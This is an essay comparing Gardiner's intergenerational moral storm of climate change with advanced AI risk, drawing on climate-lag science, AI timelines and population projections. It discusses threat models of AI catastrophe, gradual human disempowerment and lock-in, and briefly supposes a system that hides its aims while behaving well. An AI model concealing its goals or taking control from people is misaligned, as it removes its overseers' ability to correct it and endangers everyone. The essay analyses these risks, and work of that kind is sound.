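# Does advanced AI risk repeat the intergenerational moral storm of climate change?

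## The perfect moral storm of climate change

A perfect moral storm is a convergence of separate problems that makes it hard for people to act ethically, even when they know roughly what they ought to do. The phrase comes from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who applied it to climate change in *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2006). He took the image from Sebastian Junger's book about the *Andrea Gail*, a fishing boat that three storms caught at sea. Gardiner's three storms are a conflict between countries, a conflict between generations, and a shortage of moral theories fit for either. He puts most weight on the conflict between generations, in which people alive now enjoy the energy from fossil fuels and people born later live with much of the damage.

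Gardiner regards that conflict as a general hazard. In *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations*, Gardiner (2022) lists nuclear proliferation, nuclear waste and intensive agriculture alongside climate change as cases where it already occurs. Whether the risks of advanced AI belong on the list is an open question. Advanced AI here means AI systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, or come close to doing so. Alignment is the task of getting such systems to pursue the aims people intend for them, including in situations that nobody tested. An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control. Timelines are estimates of how soon advanced AI will arrive, and short timelines put its arrival within about a decade.

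### Three features and the conflict between countries

Gardiner builds his argument from three features of climate change, each of which can be understood spatially or temporally. Dispersion of causes and effects means that the effects of an emission reach far beyond whoever produced it. Fragmentation of agency means that a vast number of people and institutions cause the problem together but have no common structure for acting together. Institutional inadequacy means that existing institutions cannot make them cooperate. In their spatial form, these features make up what Gardiner calls the global storm, and in their temporal form they make up the intergenerational storm, which he thinks is worse.

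The global storm is the familiar account of why climate policy fails. A tonne of carbon dioxide affects the climate of the whole planet wherever it is emitted, and there is no world government to order emitters to stop. Analysts usually treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma or, where the parties share a resource, as a tragedy of the commons. In this dilemma, every party would rather have everyone restrict their pollution than have no one do so, but each party, deciding for itself, prefers not to restrict its own, whatever the others do.

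An invented example shows how both claims can be true. Suppose that cutting emissions costs a country 3 units and brings a benefit of 2 to itself and 2 to its neighbour. If both countries cut, each ends up 1 better off than if neither had. But whatever its neighbour does, each country saves 3 and loses only 2 by not cutting. So neither cuts, and both miss out on the gain.

Gardiner finds this diagnosis fairly encouraging. Parties to a commons problem can often solve it if they have other dealings with each other, as countries do in trade and security. They can agree on enforceable penalties that make free riding unprofitable, and they have a selfish reason to do so, since they suffer otherwise. He also describes obstacles to a global agreement. Because the national effects of warming are uncertain, some governments wonder whether they might do comparatively well out of it. Fossil fuels support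 existing economies, so deep cuts threaten powerful interests and ordinary ways of living. Richer countries bear most of the responsibility for emissions, while poorer ones are more vulnerable and badly placed to hold them to account. On this account, every country still has a reason to want an agreement despite these obstacles.

### The conflict between generations

The reasoning so far depends on the assumption that each government represents both its current and future citizens, including those who will be alive in 2150. Gardiner drops this assumption. If governments favour the people alive now, a climate agreement that would benefit a country's citizens across generations may not benefit the current citizens who have to pay for it.

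The climate's slowness allows this bias to operate. Gardiner quotes the scientist David Archer's estimate that 17 to 33 per cent of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the atmosphere after a thousand years. Gardiner draws several consequences from such figures. The build-up is hard to reverse, so stabilising it requires planning well in advance. The warming people experience now comes mainly from past emissions, which obscures the link between cause and effect, and by the time conditions look bad, much more change is already on its way. The full effects of present emissions arrive long after the next election or the end of a politician's career, and largely after the people who used the energy have died.

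Fragmentation is also harder to overcome across time. States could in principle unite and act as a single agent, but people who live at different times can at best act *as if* they were one. Later people cannot punish earlier ones, bargain with them or return a favour, so the usual remedies for a commons problem are unavailable. The result is intergenerational buck-passing, in which a generation secures benefits or avoids burdens in ways that leave its successors worse off. Gardiner models this formally as the pure intergenerational problem, in which generations never overlap.

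A generation faces two commons problems at once, one among the countries of its own time and another that also includes everyone who will live in those countries later. Solving the first probably requires much smaller cuts in emissions than solving the second. Governments might therefore cooperate sincerely and solve the first problem but leave the second almost untouched. Gardiner has used this to explain why climate agreements from Kyoto to Paris have been weak.

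Delay increases the eventual warming and allows more investment in fossil-fuel infrastructure, which raises the cost of changing course later. In 2006 emissions were growing at around 2 per cent a year, which compounds to 22 per cent in ten years and 35 per cent in fifteen. Gardiner adds that if delay pushes a later generation past a dangerous threshold, that generation may have to emit still more in self-defence. It could perhaps justify that choice, but its successors would suffer for it and might face the same choice themselves.

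How much of the harm falls on people not yet born is disputed, and some critics doubt that the time lag still matters much now that large impacts may be close. Gardiner (2026), in *We Never Had Paris*, rejects that view because seas will go on rising for centuries to millennia. But he also cites research on lifetime exposure to extreme events, which found that on a path to 3°C of warming, children under eight in 2020 face an almost fivefold increase, while people over 55 that year will notice relatively little change. Climate change therefore passes harm from old to young among people already alive, as well as from the living to the unborn, though only the unborn have no way to object.

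### Weak theories and moral corruption

Even a generation that wanted to treat its successors fairly would have trouble working out what fairness requires. Gardiner calls this the theoretical storm. He argues that the best available moral theories run into severe difficulties over scientific uncertainty, fairness between generations, animals and nature, and what he calls contingent persons, whose existence depends on the choice under discussion. A large change in energy policy alters where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so it changes who is alive a century or so later. Someone born into a hotter world might not have existed under the cleaner policy, so it is hard to say that the dirtier policy made that person worse off.

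Uncertainty creates further problems, especially for cost-benefit analysis. The results depend heavily on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a future cost or benefit counts for less than a present one. At a rate *r*, a cost *C* that falls *t* years from now counts today as *C*/(1 + *r*)^*t*. A million dollars of damage a hundred years away counts as about $370,000 at a rate of 1 per cent and about $7,600 at 5 per cent. A difference of a few percentage points can therefore decide whether prevention appears worth paying for. Gardiner mentions simple calculations with high discount rates among the considerations that politicians emphasise to make inaction look excusable.

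The philosopher Marcello Di Paola objected that if theory is this weak, Gardiner has no right to accuse anyone of wronging the future. He complained that Gardiner warns of a theoretical storm but then relies on clear duties when he needs them. Gardiner (2013), in *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, replied that lacking a robust theory is different from lacking all moral judgement. People can recognise a plain case of wrongdoing without a complete account of what would have been right. The reply seems sound, but it helps only with plain cases, and much actual policy concerns how much one generation should give up for another.

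Together the storms encourage what Gardiner calls moral corruption, a distortion of moral reasoning that lets people avoid admitting they are exploiting others. Its many forms include distraction and unreasonable doubt. Speaking to the University of Washington for *Climate change stirs perfect moral storm, prof says* (2011), he explained that future generations are so exposed to it because, unlike the victims in most conflicts, they cannot speak out or press those who harm them to be consistent. A convenient argument may therefore go unchallenged for a long time.

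Gardiner's most provocative example concerns scholars' use of the prisoner's dilemma to explain climate change. This account assumes that governments already look after their future citizens, and it directs attention to quarrels between states, which suits the current generation very well. Gardiner suggests that this convenience may partly explain the account's popularity. That is hard to test, because the account could be popular simply because game theorists already had a well-studied model. His wider argument depends only on the weaker claim that people who gain from a distorted picture have a motive to accept it.

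### What the 2011 book adds

Gardiner expanded the paper into a book of nearly 500 pages, *A Perfect Moral Storm: The Ethical Tragedy of Climate Change* (2011). The book adds an ecological storm, which concerns the treatment of the nonhuman world, and has chapters on cost-benefit analysis and geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate. In a chapter on abrupt climate change, Gardiner argues that the prospect of a nearer disaster could start an intergenerational arms race and leave everyone worse off, rather than frighten people into cooperating. He illustrates how people talk themselves out of a duty with Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*, in which John Dashwood promises his dying father that he will help his half-sisters and his wife Fanny then persuades him not to.

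The book's best-known phrase, "the tyranny of the contemporary", is Gardiner's name for the power of present people over those who come later. The review *A Perfect Moral Storm* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes this power as asymmetric because present people can damage the prospects of future people, who can do nothing in return and so cannot bargain or check that power. In his 2022 essay, Gardiner compares it with the tyranny of the majority in a democracy. He argues that both are standing threats, which institutions should guard against even when no one is abusing the power.

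Gardiner's core case is a good that brings modest benefits to the group that consumes it and severe harm to every later group. He chose the case so that people with different moral theories could all condemn it. A utilitarian can object that the harm exceeds the benefits, and others can call the practice unjust, reckless or callous. Di Paola is less sure that such conduct is always wrong for a government. He thinks a government has duties first to living citizens and then, less stringently, to the next couple of generations. Gardiner answers that anyone who limits duties in this way has to explain why severe harm to the generation after that should be permissible. This is a reasonable demand, though it may be possible to meet.

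In *Intergenerational Tyranny and Capitalist Markets*, Fritsch says he has long been convinced of the importance of the intergenerational storm, but argues that an explanation of weak climate policy must also include the role of capitalist markets.

### Conditions for an intergenerational storm

Gardiner's 2006 paper is about climate change and contains no test for other problems. The checklist below is reconstructed from the paper, mainly its account of the intergenerational storm, and draws partly on his later work.

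1. Benefits come early and costs come late. With fossil fuels, cheap energy comes at once, and a large share of the damage falls on people who had no part in using it. If the costs arrived while the beneficiaries were still alive, the problem would be imprudence, or a conflict among contemporaries.

2. Those who decide care mainly about their own time. This need not mean that individuals are selfish. Gardiner, in *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future*, thinks that many people do care about future generations, but that existing institutions have no good way to register the concern, so policy comes out as if nobody had it.

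3. Later people cannot sanction earlier ones. In the pure case they never coexist, which rules out penalties, bargaining and reciprocity. Where generations overlap, the young have some influence over the old, though Gardiner doubts that this resolves the basic problem.

4. Each generation faces the same choice. Every new generation gains the power to pass costs on as soon as it gains the power to decide. Gianfranco Pellegrino, another of Gardiner's critics, argued that in the climate case the first polluting generation had already fixed the fate of the rest. Gardiner replied that warming over this century still depends heavily on emissions yet to come, so later generations can add to the harm or limit it.

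5. Delay makes the problem worse. Waiting must increase the eventual damage, the cost of preventing it, or both. Otherwise a generation that did nothing would merely hand on the problem it had inherited.

Early benefits, a short time horizon and freedom from sanction are enough for one generation to pass the buck. When each generation faces the same choice and delay makes the problem worse, a single wrong becomes a growing series of wrongs, and the most distant people risk bearing the heaviest burden. A problem could meet the first three conditions but not the fourth, repeated choice, for instance if one generation made a decision that no later generation could make again. Its successors might be just as badly off, or worse, but they would not be passing the buck themselves.

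## How long after the cause the harm arrives

Gardiner's intergenerational storm starts from benefits that come early and harms that come late. Discussions of climate "lag" tend to mix up three kinds of lateness: how long an action takes to have its greatest effect (time to peak), how long that effect then lasts (persistence), and the further harm it sets off, which builds up over a much longer period (slow secondary damage). A sea flood, for instance, peaks within hours, leaves fields salty for years and may empty a village over the following decades. We therefore can't tell from the word "lag" alone whether the people who caused a harm will live to suffer from it.

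### Warming arrives quickly and stays

In 2006 Gardiner described climate change as "severely lagged", "seriously backloaded" and "substantially deferred". Part of his evidence was Archer's estimate that 10 to 15 per cent of fossil carbon is still in the air after ten thousand years, and 7 per cent after a hundred thousand. These figures don't show how soon the warming peaks. On that point Gardiner relied on studies from 2001 and 2005, which implied that by 2000 the world was already committed to at least another 0.5°C of warming, and perhaps more than 1°C, on top of the 0.6°C observed by then.

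Ricke and Caldeira (2014), in *Maximum warming occurs about one decade after carbon dioxide emission*, calculated how long a single emission takes to cause its maximum warming. They combined results from 15 carbon-cycle models and 20 physical-climate models, which gave 6,000 possible climate responses. The median time to maximum warming was 10.1 years, with a 90 per cent range of 6.6 to 30.7 years.

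Two processes have opposing effects on the warming during that decade. The upper ocean absorbs heat, which slows the warming of the air, but this effect weakens as the water warms. Meanwhile the ocean and plants take up some of the carbon dioxide, which weakens the greenhouse effect. After about ten years the two processes balance and the warming stops growing. Most of it then persists for more than a century, according to *CO2 warming effects felt just a decade after being emitted* (2014), a summary of the research by the journal's publisher, IOP Publishing. Ricke and Caldeira concluded that people who cut emissions will see some of the benefit in their own lifetimes, though well after the next election.

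Many economists had assumed a much longer wait. Dietz and Venmans (2018), in *Cumulative carbon emissions and economic policy*, found that in DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used model of climate and the economy, the warming from an emission takes 40 years to peak. They proposed a simpler equation:

d*T*/d*t* = *ε*(*ζS* − *T*)

Here *T* is the warming so far, *S* is all the carbon dioxide emitted so far, *ζ* is the warming per unit emitted, and *ε* sets how quickly *T* adjusts. The adjustment takes five to ten years. When emissions stop, *S* stops growing and *T* settles at *ζS*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate of *ζ* is 1.65°C per thousand billion tonnes of carbon. At emissions of about ten billion tonnes of carbon a year, close to the present rate, each year adds roughly a sixtieth of a degree. The equation is an approximation and covers only carbon dioxide.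 Dietz and Venmans use it to argue that cutting emissions avoids damage almost immediately, which makes substantial early cuts worthwhile.

The ten-year figure is too low for larger emissions. Zickfeld and Herrington (2015), in *The time lag between a carbon dioxide emission and maximum warming*, noted that Ricke and Caldeira had tested a single burst of 100 billion tonnes of carbon, about ten years' worth at the present rate. In their own climate model, a burst of that size produced its maximum warming after 11 years, while 1,000 billion tonnes took 31 years and 5,000 billion took 785. After a larger burst, the carbon dioxide in the air declines more slowly, and its greenhouse effect declines more slowly still because it depends on the logarithm of the concentration. But temperatures can rise very little in the years before the peak. With 1,000 billion tonnes, 93 per cent of the maximum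 warming had arrived within ten years, so the later peak hardly changes who feels most of the warming.

### What happens when emissions stop

Gardiner's claim about committed warming raises the related question of how much further the temperature would rise if emissions stopped altogether. Climate scientists call this change the zero emissions commitment. Earlier experiments gave a best estimate close to zero, with either slight warming or slight cooling possible. Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues (2025), in *flat10MIP*, ran several climate models with emissions of ten billion tonnes of carbon a year for a century and none afterwards. After fifty years without emissions, the effect was on average 30 per cent smaller than in the earlier experiments. Borowiak, King and colleagues (2025), in *Revised estimates of temperature changes under net zero CO2 emissions*, filtered out natural variability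 and found a median cooling of 0.19°C after fifty years, with a range from 0.44°C of cooling to 0.04°C of warming.

The older idea of warming "in the pipeline" is partly right. *Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment* (Sanderson et al., 2026) calculates that fifty years after emissions stop, the ocean's delayed response adds about 0.2°C of warming, while land and sea absorb enough carbon dioxide to offset about as much. The full delayed warming would occur only if the atmosphere's composition stayed fixed, which would require continued emissions. The paper estimates that even if current models understated this full warming by 0.5°C, the temperature fifty years after emissions stop would be only about 0.05°C higher than projected.

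This holds best for moderate warming and for the first century. In preliminary results from Gibbs, Jones and colleagues (2026), *State Dependence of Zero Emissions Commitment (ZEC) in Multi-Model TIPMIP Simulations*, the temperature stays roughly level if emissions stop at or below 2°C of warming, but in most models it keeps rising if emissions stop later. In the model used in *Temporary carbon storage can mitigate slow-responding climate changes*, the temperature holds steady for about a century and then rises slowly over several more, probably because thawing permafrost releases carbon.

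Other parts of the climate keep changing even when the average temperature does not. *Detectability of Post-Net Zero Climate Changes and the Effects of Delay* (King, 2025) used simulations that ran for a thousand years after emissions reached net zero, when people add no more carbon dioxide than they remove. Detectable changes continued for centuries, including warming in much of the Southern Hemisphere and cooling in much of the Northern. Sea-level rise, melting ice sheets and lasting damage to ecosystems are slower still, and Ricke and Caldeira expected some of these effects to arrive hundreds or thousands of years after the emission.

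The description "seriously backloaded" is right for the seas and ice but mostly wrong for temperature. Most of the further warming that Gardiner described as already on its way will come from people continuing to use power stations and vehicles, which is an economic delay that a government can shorten.

His wider claim, that later generations bear most of the cost, still holds because the warming lasts so long. If the warming from one emission builds up evenly over ten years and then holds level for another 490, a person who lives for fifty years after the emission experiences about 9 per cent of the total, measured in degrees multiplied by years. Later people experience the rest. Zickfeld and Herrington write that cuts made today "will equally benefit current and future generations". That may be fair when the current generation is compared with any single later one, but there are many later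 generations. People alive now have a selfish reason to prevent their own 9 per cent, which justifies some cuts, but probably far fewer than the full 500 years of warming would justify.

### AI harms on the same clocks

The delay is harder to measure for AI than for a tonne of carbon, whose effect scientists can follow from a known date. An AI harm might be caused by a piece of research, the training of a system, or many separate decisions to use it. This section sorts harms by how long they arrive after the decision to build or use the system, and the sorting is rougher than the climate figures.

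| Harm | Time to peak | Persistence | Slow secondary damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming from carbon dioxide | About a decade | Centuries or longer | Rising seas, melting ice, thawing permafrost |
| AI harms already occurring | Usually short | Varies, and people can repair much of it | Lost trust, lost skills |
| Sudden AI catastrophe | Short once a system acts | Permanent | None after extinction; otherwise, life without control |
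| Gradual loss of human influence | Unknown | Perhaps permanent | Losses in the economy, politics and culture feed one another |
| Lock-in | No fixed point | Indefinite | Grows as later people come to want something different |

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists the harms that researchers already study, including manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, leaks of personal data, discrimination, surveillance and the loss of jobs to automation. Most of these reach their victims quickly, while the people who profit from them are still alive, so the serious questions of justice they raise are mainly between contemporaries. The energy used to train AI is an exception, because any carbon dioxide it produces causes harm with the same long delay as other emissions.

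Writing on AI risk focuses mainly on what Kasirzadeh calls a "decisive" catastrophe, an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The delay between cause and harm could be very short. It could also include a period in which a system hides its aims and behaves well, but that period need not outlast the people who built the system. The builders would probably suffer along with everyone else, whereas people who burn coal can die before the sea rises. Whether most people alive today would live to see such a catastrophe depends on when advanced AI arrives.

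Kasirzadeh is more interested in what she calls accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a further shock causes an irrecoverable collapse. Her example is set in 2040, a date that is part of the story and not a forecast. Its title, "the perfect storm MISTER", comes from the Junger book from which Gardiner also took his image. In the story, fabricated images and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025.

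Kasirzadeh compares this process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission looks trivial but the total is dangerous. The comparison is useful but imperfect. Carbon dioxide stays in the air whatever people do next, whereas engineers can restart a power grid and courts can compensate someone whom an algorithm treated unfairly. She allows for such recoveries, so her argument depends on something that outlasts the repairs, such as public distrust. Warming also rises roughly in proportion to total emissions, so every tonne adds to the damage. In her scenario, most of the damage comes only after a threshold is crossed, and she leaves others to locate it. If she is right, accumulative AI risk may be more backloaded than warming from carbon dioxide, because people could weaken society's defences for years and see only a small part of the harm.

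### A gradual loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any sudden event or any AI system plotting against them. It argues that economies and governments currently serve human needs fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more fundamentally because companies and states cannot function without human work. About 60 per cent of American national income goes to labour, and consumers account for around 70 per cent of spending.

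If AI systems do most of the work, that dependence fades. Wages are no longer the main way money reaches people, so their spending no longer steers production. A government that taxes the profits of AI has less need of educated, productive or contented citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their populations. Automated police and armies remove another check, because human soldiers can refuse an order. In culture, AI systems could produce and select most of what people read and watch, so that ideas no longer have to benefit human communities to spread.

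People could try to use one of these systems to correct another, but this may only move the problem from one system to the other. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This solves the economic problem, but citizens now depend on the state for their living. Because the state no longer depends on them for revenue, they have less political power to protect the payments.

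The gains come before the harm in this account. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In a simplified model they present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. One generation could live through the prosperous stage and leave the collapse to later ones. This sequence fits Gardiner's description of early benefits and late harms better than the warming from a single emission does.

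Whether one generation would escape the harm depends on how quickly people lose influence to AI, and Kulveit and colleagues do not give dates. If the process takes fifteen years, most of the people who enjoyed the cheap services will also lose their influence, but if it takes eighty, they will have passed the loss to their grandchildren. Some of the mechanisms suggest that it would be fast, since a company can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training.

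Resistance could slow or reverse the process. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios society moves towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have usually fought over technologies that threatened their livelihoods or status. Jedlička expects movements, counter-movements and differences between countries to produce many paths, some of which reverse.

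Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, replying that competition would push aside companies and states that held back, and that growing economic power would buy influence over politics and public opinion. Neither side has evidence to settle the matter, because no society has yet been able to do without human labour. But Jedlička's criticism does show that, unlike the persistence of carbon, what Kulveit and colleagues call "effectively irreversible" is a prediction about politics, which people could prove wrong. Their best chance would come early, while employers and governments still need them, because strikes and tax revolts lose their force once AI does the work.

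Some of the harm from advanced AI could come before the technology does, whereas emissions warm the planet only after they occur. Jedlička's "social singularity" is an upheaval caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, whether or not the technology arrives. He models it on the bank run, in which a false belief that a bank will fail makes it fail. Kulveit and colleagues describe a less dramatic case, in which firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over. These early harms fall on people who are alive now, including students choosing what to learn.

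### Lock-in

Lock-in is a state of affairs that later people can no longer change. Gradual disempowerment could lead to lock-in, but a few people with full control of AI could also bring it about on purpose. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes several ways this might work. A ruler with loyal automated armies and officials would need far fewer human supporters. Surveillance and accurate lie detection would expose opponents early. Other technologies might let those in power shape the preferences of future generations so that nobody wished to rebel, and a single world government would have no rival state to bring it down. The paper calls *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman the best extended discussion of the subject.

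Dictatorships have usually ended because rulers died, supporters defected or competitors won, and each of the mechanisms above removes one of these endings. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that many such mechanisms could arrive in quick succession if AI greatly speeds up technological progress. It is less clear that they would hold if several powerful institutions with conflicting values coexisted, since each would have a reason to disrupt the others.

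Lock-in can happen without a tyrant to impose it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models a group of humans and AIs who learn partly from one another's reported beliefs. A matrix **W** records how much weight each member gives to each other member, and its spectral radius *ρ*(**W**) measures whether a belief grows stronger or weaker as it circulates. If *ρ*(**W**) is below 1, every member's estimate converges on the truth with probability 1. If it is above 1, at least one member's estimate has zero probability of converging on the truth, and if **W** is also invertible, the same is true for every member.

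The threshold is easy to reach. Suppose one AI system talks with a hundred people, and each side discounts the other's reports by a factor of ten. A belief that passes from the AI to all of them and back returns with a strength of 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so any greater trust makes it grow. According to the paper, other forces pull real groups away from this trap. The theorem also describes what happens in the limit, so it doesn't give a number of years.

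The timing of harm from lock-in resembles the long tail of carbon dioxide without the early peak. The people who fix the arrangement presumably like it, and their contemporaries may not mind it. The harm grows as later people learn more or want something different but cannot act on it. They are also worse placed than people who inherit a warmer planet, who can build sea walls and might, at great expense, remove carbon from the air. Sanderson and colleagues simulated such a removal in *flat10MIP*, and it lowered the temperature. By definition, nobody can undo a true lock-in, though one can doubt whether any human arrangement would be that durable.

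### How evident the conflict between generations is

Ojanen (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Governance Problems*, compares the risks of climate change and AI on eight attributes: scientific certainty, spread over space, spread over time, linearity, path dependence, accountability, society's capacity to address the problem, and cost. Ojanen concludes that climate change involves "a more evident intergenerational conflict" and might therefore be harder to govern. Ojanen adds that in extreme cases both problems could produce irreversible lock-in, such as when the climate crosses a tipping point or people create misaligned advanced AI, and recommends precaution against each.

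The conclusion fits the AI harms already occurring and a sudden catastrophe, which would strike the people who caused it. It is harder to apply to slow harms. Gradual disempowerment could bring prosperity to one generation and harm a later one, and lock-in could bind people born centuries after the decision. If either happened over several decades, the conflict between generations might be as severe as the one over climate.

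A conflict between generations over AI would still be less evident than the one over climate change, and Ojanen's claim is defensible because it is about how evident the conflict is. Warming rises roughly in step with total emissions, so a scientist can estimate how much warming a given decade's emissions caused and how much of it later people will inherit. Nobody can make the same calculation for a decade of handing decisions to AI systems. A conflict that is hard to see may also be harder to govern, which counts against Ojanen's suggestion that climate change is the more challenging problem.

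Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national income separately from labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much widely read or watched material comes from people. A long enough record of these figures would help show whether human influence was shrinking over years or over generations.

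## Whether short timelines make AI risk a problem for the living

A sudden AI catastrophe would kill whoever was alive when it struck. If advanced AI is only a few years away, nearly all of those people are alive today. Several writers conclude that self-interest is reason enough to take the danger seriously, without a theory of duties to future generations. If they are right, Gardiner's intergenerational storm has little to do with sudden AI catastrophes, and the obstacles to preventing one arise between people living at the same time.

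### The argument from self-interest

The best-known version of the argument is *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2022). He was writing for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many of them introduced AI risk through longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority. Alexander thought this was a poor way to persuade anyone. He cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. Given those dates, he wrote, anyone under about fifty might die of unaligned AI along with everyone they know, so effective altruists don't need to begin with people living in the year 30,000.

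Alexander also thought that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists would seldom disagree in practice. To produce a disagreement, he had to invent a choice between a guarantee of lifting a billion people out of poverty and a 1 per cent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. A short-termist would then be indifferent, but a longtermist would choose the chance of preventing the war, because the war would also stop later generations from being born. Alexander doubted that anyone would ever face such a choice, since nobody can guarantee that a billion people will be lifted out of poverty.

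The journalist Matthew Yglesias made a similar argument in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*. He imagined researchers on a malaria project who discover a new parasite that is likely to wipe out humanity within the lifetimes of people now alive. They would have to persuade others that the parasite was real, but hardly anyone would need persuading that it mattered. In his view, the controversial claim about AI risk is likewise the empirical one, that current research might well lead to extinction within a few decades.

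Herd (2024), in *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*, gave a more practical reason to stress the near term: most people barely care about possibilities even twenty years away. He noticed that people who first say AI would not kill anyone often reveal later in the conversation that they think it won't arrive in their lifetimes. His point is about persuasion, but it also limits the argument, because if people neglect their own prospects twenty years from now, self-interest will move them only when they expect the danger sooner.

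### How soon advanced AI might arrive

Much of the recent evidence on timing comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of them in software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the trend held, models would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in a little under two years.

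The trend looks fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The time horizons themselves were less certain. One kind of systematic error could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, which is about four months of growth at the present rate.

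It is less clear how closely these tasks resemble other intellectual work. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and works best when a computer can check them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also set tasks that call for judgement. Its staff considered none of the new AI tests that models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

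Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger case that progress is slower. He compares extrapolations from METR's tests with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's observed horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If real-world horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, a gap of that size would put them only about a year and a half behind. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the delay could be much longer.

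Past forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with eighteen months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen. Todd himself, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September.

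AI researchers have made the same error in surveys. In December 2024, more than a thousand of them estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. But Todd adds that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

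Researchers' forecasts for full automation are hard to interpret. In a 2023 survey, their combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. For automating every occupation, the corresponding dates were 2037 and 2116. A machine that was better at every task could presumably do every job, so the gap of almost seventy years between the two medians probably reflects the wording more than the technology. Still, many of these researchers evidently expected a slow transition.

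*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes one of the fastest timelines. In it, AI systems take over coding and then reach superintelligence, with abilities far beyond those of any person, within a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the same transition would happen between late 2027 and the middle of 2029, though they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it. But in January 2026 Kokotajlo's range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, with a 10 per cent chance of an earlier date and a 10 per cent chance of a later one.

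AI could also speed up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses METR's assessment that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. These employees know things that outsiders do not, but they also work among people who tend to expect rapid progress.

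Overall, the evidence makes it quite likely that advanced AI will arrive within a decade, but there is a real possibility that it will take several decades. Even if it arrived in 2029, it could cause a catastrophe only much later, or never. Some researchers expect the danger to follow closely. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

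### How many people now alive would die

Everyone alive today will be at least twenty in twenty years, so the number of them still living then will equal the number of people aged twenty or over. United Nations projections by age provide this number, and the same method works for any other date. The table gives rounded estimates based on the UN's medium projection and a present population of 8.3 billion. It assumes a sudden catastrophe that kills everyone, and multiplies the number of people alive today who would still be living when it happens by the chance of the catastrophe.

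| Years until the catastrophe | People now alive who would still be living | Share of today's population | Share of the dead who are alive today | Expected deaths among people now alive, 1% risk | The same, 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 billion | 96% | 93% | 80 million | 800 million |
| 20 | 7.0 billion | 84% | 74% | 70 million | 700 million |
| 60 | 2.8 billion | 34% | 27% | 28 million | 280 million |

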